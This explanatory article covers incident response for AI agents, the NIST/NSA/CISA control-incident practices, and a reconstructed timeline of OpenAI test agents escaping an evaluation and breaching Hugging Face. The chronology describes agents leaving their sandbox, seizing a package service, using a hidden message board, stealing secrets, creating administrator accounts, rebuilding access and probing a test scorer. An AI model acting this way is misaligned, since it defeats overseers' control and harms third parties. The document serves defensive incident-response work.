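# Incident response for AI agents: machine-speed and multi-agent failures under human oversight

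## What an AI agent incident is and how incident response works

Incident response is the work of noticing that something has gone wrong in an organisation's computer systems, stopping it from spreading, finding the cause, restoring service and telling the people affected. It was developed to deal with human intruders and malicious software, and now has to cover AI agents too. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell (a command line), a browser or a database. It can delete data, misuse a password or attack an outside system even though nobody told it to. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Responders to such an incident do the same work as before, but they often have less time, and the agent may be doing the damage through an account that their own organisation issued.

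### Security operations and the response cycle

Larger organisations have a security operations centre, an in-house or hired team that works in shifts to monitor their systems and read alerts. Monitoring software raises an alert when activity matches a rule or departs from the usual pattern, for example when an account logs in from a new country or deletes a thousand files in a minute. Most alerts prove harmless, so analysts spend much of their day sorting them.

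Centres differ a good deal in how well they do this. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two tests in which staff of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) played the attackers at the request of the organisations being tested. At the first organisation, they breached several workstations and moved on to further systems, and the centre never flagged them. At the second, the centre caught and isolated the initial intrusion attempt.

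Once an analyst decides that an alert is real, the team follows a playbook, a written procedure for one kind of incident that states who does what, in which order and on whose authority. For a stolen password, the steps might be to lock the account, end its open sessions, check what it was used to access and issue a new password. Some of the people named in a playbook may work for other organizations. Morgan Lewis' *NIST Releases Updated Incident Response Guidance Under Its Cybersecurity Framework* (2025) notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends sharing the work with outside specialists, as long as a contract sets out who is responsible for what.

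The standard reference for all this is NIST's Special Publication 800-61, which first appeared in 2004 and which NIST revised in 2012 and 2025, according to the history in Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. Many teams still learn the four phases of the older edition, and PagerDuty's *The Incident Response Lifecycle for DevOps Teams* sets them out:

1. Preparation: setting up tools, roles and communication plans beforehand.
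2. Detection and analysis: spotting possible incidents, reading the alerts and working out how far the trouble extends.
3. Containment, eradication and recovery: limiting the damage, removing the cause and restoring normal operation.
4. Post-incident activity: reviewing what happened and improving the next response.

The phases form a cycle because lessons from the fourth phase are used in the first. Containment means stopping an incident from doing further harm before anyone has removed its cause. Responders often have to contain an incident before they understand it.

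The 2025 edition, revision 3, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. It is organised around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general catalogue of security outcomes grouped into six "functions": Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST (2025) said when announcing the revision that all six matter to incident response. According to ExecutiveGov, Govern, Identify and Protect cover prevention, preparation and improvements based on past incidents, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, including reporting and notification. Nelson says the older editions helped an organisation build a response team as a new function, whereas revision 3 makes response part of the whole security strategy. On that view, deciding which accounts may delete client files is part of incident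 response, even if somebody does it a year before anything goes wrong.

### How agents strain an ordinary playbook

Suppose an accounting firm has an agent tidy its shared drive every night, archiving old client folders and deleting duplicates. The language model reads the file listing and picks the next step. The harness, the software around the model, gives it tools to list, move and delete files, runs the actions it picks and records them. The agent logs on to the drive with its own account and access token (a string of characters that works like a key), which together make up its agent identity. The trajectory is the full record of one night's run: the inputs, the model's reasoning where available, each tool call and each result. The firm is the operator because it runs the agent, even though another company built the model.

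One night the agent starts deleting client folders that it should have archived, one a second. An analyst who opens the alert after ten minutes finds 600 folders gone. If it takes another twenty minutes to reach someone with the authority to switch the agent off, 1,800 will be gone. A playbook in which a person must approve every step works tolerably well against an intruder who explores a network over several days, but it is too slow here because the agent can do its damage before anyone approves a response.

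Speed was one of several problems that practitioners raised at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. They warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, though the arithmetic of the shared drive suggests why they hold it. More than 400 people took part, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting Internal Report 8621 on 2 November. "SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI. An executive order directs federal agencies to use it in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, so the term implies nothing about how capable a system is.

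An incident is harder to detect when the agent has valid credentials. The accounting firm's agent used its own account, and deleting files was part of its job, so a rule that looks for strange logins will not fire. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the NIST report, conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised agent actions. The drive's log would still show every deletion, but to tell whether a deletion was a mistake, the analyst needs the trajectory and the agent's original instructions.

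Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the failure from the same input, because language models can give different outputs under similar conditions. An engineer who reruns the task without an error therefore learns less than they would with ordinary software. If the agent makes the error in one run out of fifty, and the runs are independent, twenty reruns in a row will all be error-free about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), even if nobody has fixed anything.

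Agents also affect one another. Suppose the firm runs a second agent that reads the first one's nightly notes and removes backups of any folder the notes list as a duplicate. Disconnecting the first agent's machine does not stop the second agent, which already has the notes. The notes are a shared channel, which is anything through which agents can affect one another, such as messages, files, memory stores, queues or common credentials. Even a single agent may reach several tools and connected services, so the workshop participants doubted that isolating one host would be enough. They wanted more attention to containment by authorisation, in which responders revoke the agent's permissions wherever it runs.

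Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, goes further and considers that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately address situations unique to AI. It is concerned, among other things, that responders who cannot see why a system acted, or how far the effects reach, may overreact and suspend everything. That could lead to a wrongful stop, which means pausing or shutting down an agent or service that was doing nothing harmful. The accounting firm, for example, could halt a payroll agent that had done nothing wrong.

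Much of established incident response still applies unchanged to agents. The firm would have lost fewer folders if it had let the agent archive but not delete, and it would recover faster from a backup that the agent's account could not touch. Teams still need an inventory of what they run, protected logs, named people with authority, rehearsals, and contracts that require suppliers to help. Those contracts probably matter more than before, because an outside vendor may hold the trajectory. Agents mostly change the order and timing of decisions, and the evidence people use to make them.

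### The Key Practices and their definitions

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published guidance written specifically for agents that act outside their instructions: NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (The NSA is the National Security Agency.) The agencies set out ten voluntary practices in five stages, Prepare, Detect, Respond, Recover and Report, with references to the Cybersecurity Framework throughout. The stages match the older schemes closely:

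| SP 800-61, older edition | SP 800-61, revision 3 | Key Practices |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Prepare |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, with part of the analysis under Respond | Detect, with analysis of evidence under Respond |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover | Respond, Recover |
| Post-incident activity | Lessons return to Govern, Identify and Protect | After-action report under Recover |
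| No separate phase for notification | Notification within Detect, Respond and Recover | Report |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to deployers, the organisations that put finished agents to work. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA has described a narrower target, particularly pre-deployment agents that run with reduced safeguards and other high-risk systems not open to the public. An accounting firm with a file-tidying agent is far from that target, but it may still have reason to read the document, because the lawyers who summarised it for The National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether an organisation designed and deployed its AI reasonably. The agencies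 themselves offer no legal guidance.

Two definitions will probably be used more widely than the rest. A *control incident* (in full, "SI control incident") occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve either to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. The incident can happen in development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to harm an outside party. A *near miss* is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

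The word "significant" has no set threshold. The agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work and tell organisations to establish their own indicators and severity scores, so two companies could count the same event differently.

The agencies contrast a control incident with a cybersecurity incident. US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the system in a cybersecurity incident is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. But an agent can also cause a control incident without attacking any computer, for example by making an unauthorised payment, contacting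 outsiders without permission or moving a machine it should have left alone.

NIST staff described a broader range of incidents at the May workshop. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separated attacks on AI from incidents in which AI is misused or malfunctions. The second category includes a chatbot helping a criminal and a model encouraging a user's delusions. Neither would count as a control incident, which requires an agent to overstep its operator's limits unprompted.

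### Three cases

The accounting firm's agent can serve to test the definition. In each case below the same client folders disappear from the same drive.

In the first case, the firm's instructions say to archive client folders and never delete them, but the agent deletes them anyway. This is a control incident because nobody told the agent to delete the folders, the limit was explicit, and the loss of client records is surely significant. It is very likely a cybersecurity incident too, since the records are no longer available and the agent violated a policy. If the drive had refused the deletions because the account lacked permission, the firm would more plausibly have had a near miss. The case is harder to classify if the firm wrote only "free up some space". The operator did ask for deletions, and whether these particular ones were uninstructed depends on an implicit policy that everyone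 in the office would recognise but nobody wrote down. The agencies' definition includes implicit policies, which seems right, but a firm that wants a clear answer after an incident should write its limits down beforehand.

In the second case, somebody has sent the firm a document with hidden text that tells the agent to delete the client folders, and the agent obeys. This is prompt injection, the use of hostile text to redirect an agent. The agencies treat the resulting actions as *instructed* because an adversarial source directed them, and they treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model the same way. Instructed actions do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. Raunak and Cihon likewise list prompt injection among cybersecurity incidents, in which the AI is the target. If the agent also did damage that the hidden text never mentioned, the firm might have both a cybersecurity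 incident and a control incident.

In the third case, an intruder copies the agent's access token from an employee's laptop and uses it to delete the folders. This is credential theft with no action by the agent, and the playbook for a stolen password fits it with few changes. The drive's log looks the same as in the other two cases because it records the agent's account each time. An analyst can tell this case apart by comparing the log with the trajectory. Deletions that appear in the log but not in the trajectory suggest that someone else used the token or that the agent acted by a route the harness did not record. If the agent instead found an employee's token and used it unasked to get past a restriction, that would be a control incident.

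The definition sorts incidents by cause, but nobody knows the cause when the first alert arrives. Folders are disappearing under the agent's account, and stopping the agent while leaving its token valid would be the wrong response to the third case. A sensible first move is one that works for all three cases, such as stopping the agent and revoking its token together. Responders can classify the incident during the investigation, when they need the classification to decide what to repair and which reporting rules apply.

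### The objection from deployers and victims

TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* makes the sharpest criticism so far. Its author is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor with a commercial interest in deployers feeling exposed, but the argument still deserves an answer. The article says that between July and October 2026 four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation, and the author's own tally is more than 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of the organisations on the author's list of victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. On this view, the agencies wrote mainly for a handful of laboratories and left out both the victims and the tens of thousands of enterprises that use what the laboratories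 build.

The author also complains that the definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection and backdoored models, though a deployer has to deal with them. Another complaint is that the agencies list four layers to monitor (the model, the harness, the host machine and the network) but omit identity, meaning the tokens, service accounts and access grants through which a deployed agent acts.

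Existing guidance already applies to victims and to prompt injection. If somebody else's agent enters an organisation's servers, that is an intrusion, and SP 800-61 covers intrusions. As Nelson points out, Revision 3 is for every organisation's response team, not only for those that build AI. The TechRadar article advises victims to report such an event as a cybersecurity incident. NIST's own classification puts prompt injection under the same guidance. The agencies also make some provision for outsiders by asking developers to open channels for incoming reports and to notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised.

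The complaint about identity has more merit. The agencies recommend restricting what agents can access and revoking credentials after an incident, but neither measure monitors how an agent uses its accounts. Participants in NIST's own workshop, who have no stake in Mitiga, also asked for stronger governance of non-human identities. A deployer following the Key Practices should add ordinary identity monitoring to fill this gap.

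NIST plans more guidance, and its Internal Report 8621 is the best indication of what that guidance will contain. Internal Report 8621 says, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI". NIST intends to update SP 800-61 and is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. Related work would address incidents involving autonomous agents and the AI supply chain, the logs investigators need, and how organisations share information. NIST also plans a standing community of practitioners to exchange lessons and run exercises. It has set no deadlines for this work.

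Under the proposed division, the accounting firm's prompt injection would presumably fall under Part A and its uninstructed deletion under Part B, but the two look identical for the first several minutes. If NIST keeps both parts, it should give them the same opening steps so that a responder can stop the damage before determining the cause.

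## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident from the responders' side

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into production systems at Hugging Face. The two companies' security teams were handling different parts of the same incident, but did not find this out until 20 July. Both companies have since published a good deal about what they noticed, when, and what they did next.

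The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it on its own infrastructure without the involvement of the benchmark's maintainers, according to a Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to attack software, so it was harder for the OpenAI responders watching them to tell when the agents had begun attacking the wrong software.

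Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. They took 7,677 of these on 11 July alone, or more than five a minute, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's technical report. About 4,900 date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, so the company's own defenders faced closer to 12,700.

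The best count of the agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an AI research institute that worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 went on to join the attack, so switching off even ten agents would have made little difference. OpenAI's own report gave no number, but the company called METR's figure accurate, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

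The OpenAI dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Times are in UTC.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees message-board activity and disallowed internet access | – |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | – |
| 4–5 July | A shared internal service fails; responders find that it is compromised | – |
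| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | – |
| 11 July | Agents are still running | Intrusion into production systems begins |
| 13 July | Agents are still running | Security team cuts network access; last recorded action at 14:14 |
| 16 July | – | Company discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, about its own data | Hears from OpenAI for the first time in the response |
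| 19 July | Alert at 12:03; responders begin stopping runs at 17:37 | – |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials and makes contact | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | Discloses its involvement | – |
| 23, 25 and 29 July | Shuts down the main model and its relatives in stages | – |

### The warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May a team saw an agent taking part in the message board and agents reaching the internet where OpenAI had disallowed it. The report does not name the team or state whether the team could have stopped the run. Under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, the event was at least a near miss and probably a control incident, since agents had breached explicit limits without being told to. But nothing had visibly broken, and the people who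 later led the response did not learn what the team had seen.

A better playbook would have needed only a modest rule here, that anyone who sees an agent cross an isolation boundary records it where incident responders will read it, even if no harm has followed. The team could have reported the activity without understanding it, and the report would mainly have helped the next person who saw something similar.

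About a month later, on the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator control of an internal service that supplied software packages to the test environments. On 27 June, less than 28 hours after the takeover, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services answer. This gave OpenAI a fairly prompt chance to act. The responders investigated competently, tracing the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and finding that its agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network.

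The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. My best guess is that port sweeps look normal in a test of hacking ability, so tracing the alert to ExploitGym seemed to explain it.

ExploitGym agents had permission to attack only their assigned targets, which did not include a shared package service. The on-call staff therefore needed to determine whether the activity stayed within the evaluation's limits, and they already had enough information to do so.

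A playbook could also have given them a rule for whether to pause when unsure. In a hypothetical case, a two-day pause costs $50,000 in idle machines and late results, and would prevent any breach of another company, which would cost $5 million. The pause is worth its cost if the chance of a breach exceeds 1 per cent. An operator can substitute its own figures before an alert arrives, when nobody is arguing about a particular run.

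The agents kept their access for another week. Late on 4 July, their heavy use of the package service made it fail. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and altered settings. They opened a security incident, took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt service was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after responders opened the incident, according to OpenAI's chronology. OpenAI reported the weakness to the software's developer the same day.

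The repair was quick and orderly, but cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the public internet again. The responders had fixed the weakness in the service without establishing why agents under test had taken it over or whether they would try again. OpenAI says that the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response, but the late-May team and the 27 June responders had both seen the board.

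The agents got out the second time through a different weakness that nobody at OpenAI knew about, so a more careful first repair would not have closed it. The restart is harder to defend, because agents that had found one unknown weakness in a service could be expected to look for another. A better playbook would have required a search for earlier alerts about the same test and a named person's approval before anyone resumed the evaluations. The search should have turned up the 27 June alert, which was eight days old.

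### Hugging Face's weekend

OpenAI dates the first leak of internal data from a Hugging Face production system to 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Once the agents could run their own commands there, they gained administrative and host-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together) in less than 13 hours. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The time from the first leak to the last action was just under 58 hours, which fits the "roughly two and a half days" in Hugging Face's report, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

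Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion. The company uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that correlating several such signals revealed the compromise. Accounts differ on what went wrong next. noze says that several security layers produced signals but that nobody connected them during the attack. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* says that the AI system did connect them, but that the finding was rated too low to alert the response team in time. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* gives much the same account as Recorded Future.

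The second version fits better with Hugging Face's disclosure. All three writers rely on what Hugging Face published, so a two-to-one majority is weak evidence. They do agree that the alert's severity stayed too low, which matters most for a playbook. The alert can have waited at most 58 hours, the length of the intrusion, but the agents needed only a fraction of that time.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This would help when a serious alert arrives over a weekend, but not when the system rates an alert as minor. The company therefore also needs a rule that raises the rating when several weak signals point to the same systems. For example, suspicious activity on a production server followed by the use of that server's credentials elsewhere should page a responder, even if neither event would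 do so alone.

Hugging Face could respond without knowing who the attacker was. It closed the routes used for entry, removed the intruder from the affected clusters, rebuilt compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a route, so closing one route at a time was evidently not enough.

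It is less clear how much Hugging Face did to end the attack. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that Hugging Face's team had detected and stopped the activity on its own infrastructure. But METR found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, so the attack may have been weakening before the network cut. In any case, Hugging Face could shut the agents out, but only OpenAI could stop them running.

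### Two investigations of one incident

On 16 July Hugging Face said publicly that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion and that it did not know which model the system used. The company had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. Tech Trenches gives 16 July as the date of containment, but the recorded activity had ended three days earlier.

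OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. It had been running large numbers of agents on hacking tasks that month, and some of them had taken over an internal service less than two weeks earlier. Hugging Face's post described a swarm of agents that appeared to use a security-research harness. The resemblance is clear in hindsight, but OpenAI says it had no indication of a link until 20 July.

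Evidence for a link may have been available on the 17th. When the two teams compared findings three days later, Hugging Face reported that the hostname of OpenAI's package service had turned up in its investigation. Neither company has said when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname, so it may not have been known on the 17th. Still, a developer's playbook should call for checking its own runs whenever it learns of an unexplained agent attack. The developer can ask the victim for technical traces, such as hostnames and account names, and search its logs for them. Had OpenAI asked whether its own runs were involved, instead of asking the customer's question, the two companies might have made the connection before the weekend.

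A courtesy call finally connected the two companies' responses. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair.

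### Stopping the agents

The alert that led to this discovery had reached OpenAI at 12:03 on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual use of accounts connected with the package service. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also gained full control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account.

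Responders spent some of those hours establishing that the alert was connected to ExploitGym. A playbook that let them pause the suspect workloads before identifying the cause would have saved part of that time. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert. If that rule had been in force on 19 July and responders had been paged immediately, the pause would have come about five hours earlier, before the secrets were stolen.

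In the first hours of 20 July the responders:

- terminated six pods (small groups of running programs) that the models had created
- disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages
- removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created

These numbers show roughly how far the agents had spread and why stopping the evaluation was not enough to contain the incident. An administrator account keeps working after the agent that created it has stopped. Later that day, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym and initially denied outbound network access to every workload in that research environment.

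Shutting down the model took longer. By 23 July staff had reported all workloads of the responsible model family shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights, the files that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been handling a little traffic. OpenAI does not explain the delay, but the most likely cause is that nobody had a complete list of where these models were running, which responders need to follow a playbook that tells them to shut down a model.

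### What outsiders checked

Most of this chronology relies on the companies' own accounts. The late-May sighting, the advice of 27 June and the times on 19 July all come from OpenAI. These details are embarrassing to the company, so it had little reason to invent them, but outsiders cannot tell whether the list of missed signals is complete. The public also got the list late. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it did not mention any earlier warnings. Willison's timeline of a talk OpenAI gave in early August includes the outage of 4 July but not the alert of 27 June.

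OpenAI also accepts slightly different amounts of blame in two documents it published on the same day. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post says they "should have".

METR provides the main independent check. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts along with the message-board records. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Both companies had said that the agents' goal was to steal test solutions, but METR concluded that it was mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. METR's review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or the July compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so its endorsement applies to the number of agents and what they did, but not to how well OpenAI responded.

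The two companies' accounts agree on the credentials and the dates of the intrusion, but they are not fully independent, since OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, which is a useful check but also not a fully independent one. No outside party has confirmed the claim most favourable to OpenAI, that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

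### Where the time went

The longest delays came before anyone had decided that there was an emergency:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Late-May sighting | Security incident opened on 5 July | About 40 days |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | Link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 days |
| Last intrusion activity, 13 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 6 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | Link to OpenAI, 20 July | 4 days |
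| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | First runs stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes |

If OpenAI's responders had reacted instantly on 19 July, they would have prevented five and a half hours of damage to OpenAI but none of the damage to Hugging Face. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, so even a decision that took a full day would have been fast enough. The failure was in not recognising what the alert meant and not getting it to someone who knew about the earlier sighting.

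A stop on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI stopped and made repairs on 5 July, but the agents got out again within about a day of the restart. An earlier stop with an equally quick restart might only have made the intrusion happen sooner. OpenAI also needed to properly explain the agents' behaviour, which depended on the same escalation that failed.

Reaction time mattered more at Hugging Face, where the agents spread through several clusters in half a day, but even there the delay seems to have happened because the alert was rated too low to wake anyone. Weekend staffing may have played some part at both companies, since 27 June, 5 July, 11 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. OpenAI has not cited this as a cause, and it could be coincidence, but a team that rehearses its playbook only on weekday mornings will not learn whether weekend staffing slows its response.

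## Preparing: agent inventories, authority, stop mechanisms and drills

Preparation starts with a list of the organisation's agents and where they run. OpenAI probably lacked such a list in July. The organisation then decides who may act on the list, tests its means of stopping each agent, and arranges help from vendors before it needs any.

### The agent inventory

An agent inventory lists every agent an organisation runs, in enough detail for a colleague who has never seen that agent to stop it at night. Ordinary asset lists tend to miss agents. Saul (2026), who heads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents, reports in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in responders' inventories. Incomplete asset inventories are also an older problem. New York's financial regulator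 keeps finding them at the firms it examines, according to Mondaq's *NYDFS Sets Important Expectations For Part 500 Risk Assessments*.

Here is a completed entry for an invented food wholesaler, whose agent pays suppliers' invoices:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Matches invoices to orders and pays them; at most one payment a minute and $5,000 a payment; must never change a supplier's bank details |
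| Owner | Head of accounts payable; deputy, the finance manager |
| Model and harness | Model from an outside provider, version fixed; harness hosted by a software vendor |
| Tools | Read the invoice mailbox and the order database; write to the accounting system; create bank payments |
| Credentials | Its own service account, with separate keys for the mailbox, order database, accounting system and bank |
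| Data | Invoices, suppliers' bank details, payment history |
| Shared channels | Supplier notes file, which the purchasing agent also reads and edits |
| Dependent services | Daily cash forecast; purchasing agent, which stops ordering from unpaid suppliers |
| Trajectory | Held by the harness vendor for 30 days |
| Stops, with slowest tested time | Pause in the vendor's console, 20 seconds; revoke the bank key, 6 minutes |
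| Cost of a stop | About $400 a day in lost early-payment discounts; clerks can pay urgent invoices by hand |

From the row for shared channels, a responder can see that a fault in the invoice agent may already have reached the purchasing agent. The row for dependent services helps responders avoid harming other systems when they stop an agent. Saul has seen customers improvise during an incident and do more damage than the attacker, for instance by killing an agent halfway through a job and corrupting records that other systems rely on.

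Each agent should have its own credentials, as TechRadar also advises. If the invoice and purchasing agents shared a key, revoking it to stop one would also stop the other.

A company with forty agents can't document them all in a week, so it should start with those that could do the most harm. The US national bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), takes this view in its guidance for examiners (OCC, 2026). It points out that a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. A wholesaler should therefore list its invoice agent before its marketing department's writing assistant, even if the assistant runs on a better model.

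Inventories also go out of date. One simple check is to list every non-human account that was active in the past month and look for each one in the inventory. An account without an entry belongs either to an unlisted agent or to a forgotten script, and both are worth knowing about. The check will miss agents that employees run under their own logins, so somebody should also look through expense claims for AI subscriptions.

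### Who may stop what

An analyst who finds the right entry still needs permission to act on it. The wholesaler might divide the authority like this:

| Decision | Who decides | If nobody answers within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | Any on-call analyst | Does not arise |
| Cut off a service that others use | Operations manager | Finance director, then the on-call analyst |
| Call the model provider or harness vendor | Any on-call analyst | Does not arise |
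| Approve a restart | Agent's owner and head of security together | The agent stays off until both, or their deputies, agree |

The threshold is low for pausing and high for restarting because wrongly stopping the invoice agent for a day costs $400, while a single bad payment can cost $5,000. A day's pause is therefore worth it if it has more than an 8 per cent chance of preventing one such payment. Cutting off the accounting system would halt the whole finance department, so that decision belongs to someone who can accept the loss for the company. Saul likewise recommends setting approval levels by business impact as well as technical severity.

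Deputies matter most at night and on weekends. If each person answers a night call within five minutes 80 per cent of the time, there is a 20 per cent chance that a lone approver won't answer in time. With two deputies, the chance that nobody does is less than 1 per cent (0.2³ = 0.008). This assumes that they miss calls independently, which won't hold if all three are on the same flight. Calling them one after another could take fifteen minutes, so the analyst should ring all three at once.

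The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a template for dividing up such work, a table that shows who does each task, who is accountable for it, who advises and who is kept informed. When a model is taken offline, for example, an engineer does the work, the incident commander (the person running the response) is accountable, lawyers advise and communications staff are informed. The Coalition tells readers to adapt the table. They should, because a pause on a Saturday night should not wait for legal advice, and the table has no deputies and no row for restarts.

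The second of the ten Key Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA covers organisational readiness. Under it, an organisation should start or resume training, evaluation or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Those leaders first need a structured risk assessment, which can cover several runs, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies also want outside auditors to examine an organisation's controls, monitoring and incident detection, The Vanguard USA reports. That makes sense for a laboratory testing hacking agents, but for the wholesaler, a yearly review by someone outside the finance team would probably be enough.

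Written authority also has to match permissions in the software. If the on-call analyst is authorized to revoke the bank key but has no login for the bank's portal, the company has in effect left the decision to whoever has one.

### Stop mechanisms that work without the agent

A message telling an agent to stop works only if the model reads it and complies. A dependable stop acts on something outside the model, such as the harness, the agent's credentials, its network connection or the service that receives its requests. The later containment section explains how responders use each of these. Preparation means making sure these stops exist and measuring how long each one takes.

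To measure how quickly an agent stops, an engineer can give a test copy a harmless task that writes the time to a file every second, then trigger the stop. The stopping time is the gap between the trigger and the last entry in the file. It is often longer than people expect, since some access tokens keep working until they expire, even after an administrator disables the account. The engineer should repeat the test from the on-call analyst's own laptop, and with the agent halfway through a job. The inventory should show the slowest result, because an average would hide it.

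A stop mechanism that fails one time in four would still pass ten tests in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06), so ten clean tests don't prove that it is reliable. Every agent that can do serious harm therefore needs at least two stops that don't depend on the same system. For example, if the vendor's console is down, the wholesaler can still revoke the bank key.

At one $5,000 payment a minute, an agent could cost the company $30,000 in the six minutes needed to block its key. The company can reduce this loss by lowering the payment limit or arranging a faster way to block the key.

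The first Key Practice covers technical controls, and several of them make stopping easier. NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to:

- give an agent only the access that its task requires, and tell it clearly what the task includes and excludes
- limit network access to approved destinations where possible, through a monitored gateway
- use machines that exist for a single job, and confine communication between agents to intended channels
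- find and restrict the ways an agent could keep itself running, especially by copying a model's weights or running a model unmonitored
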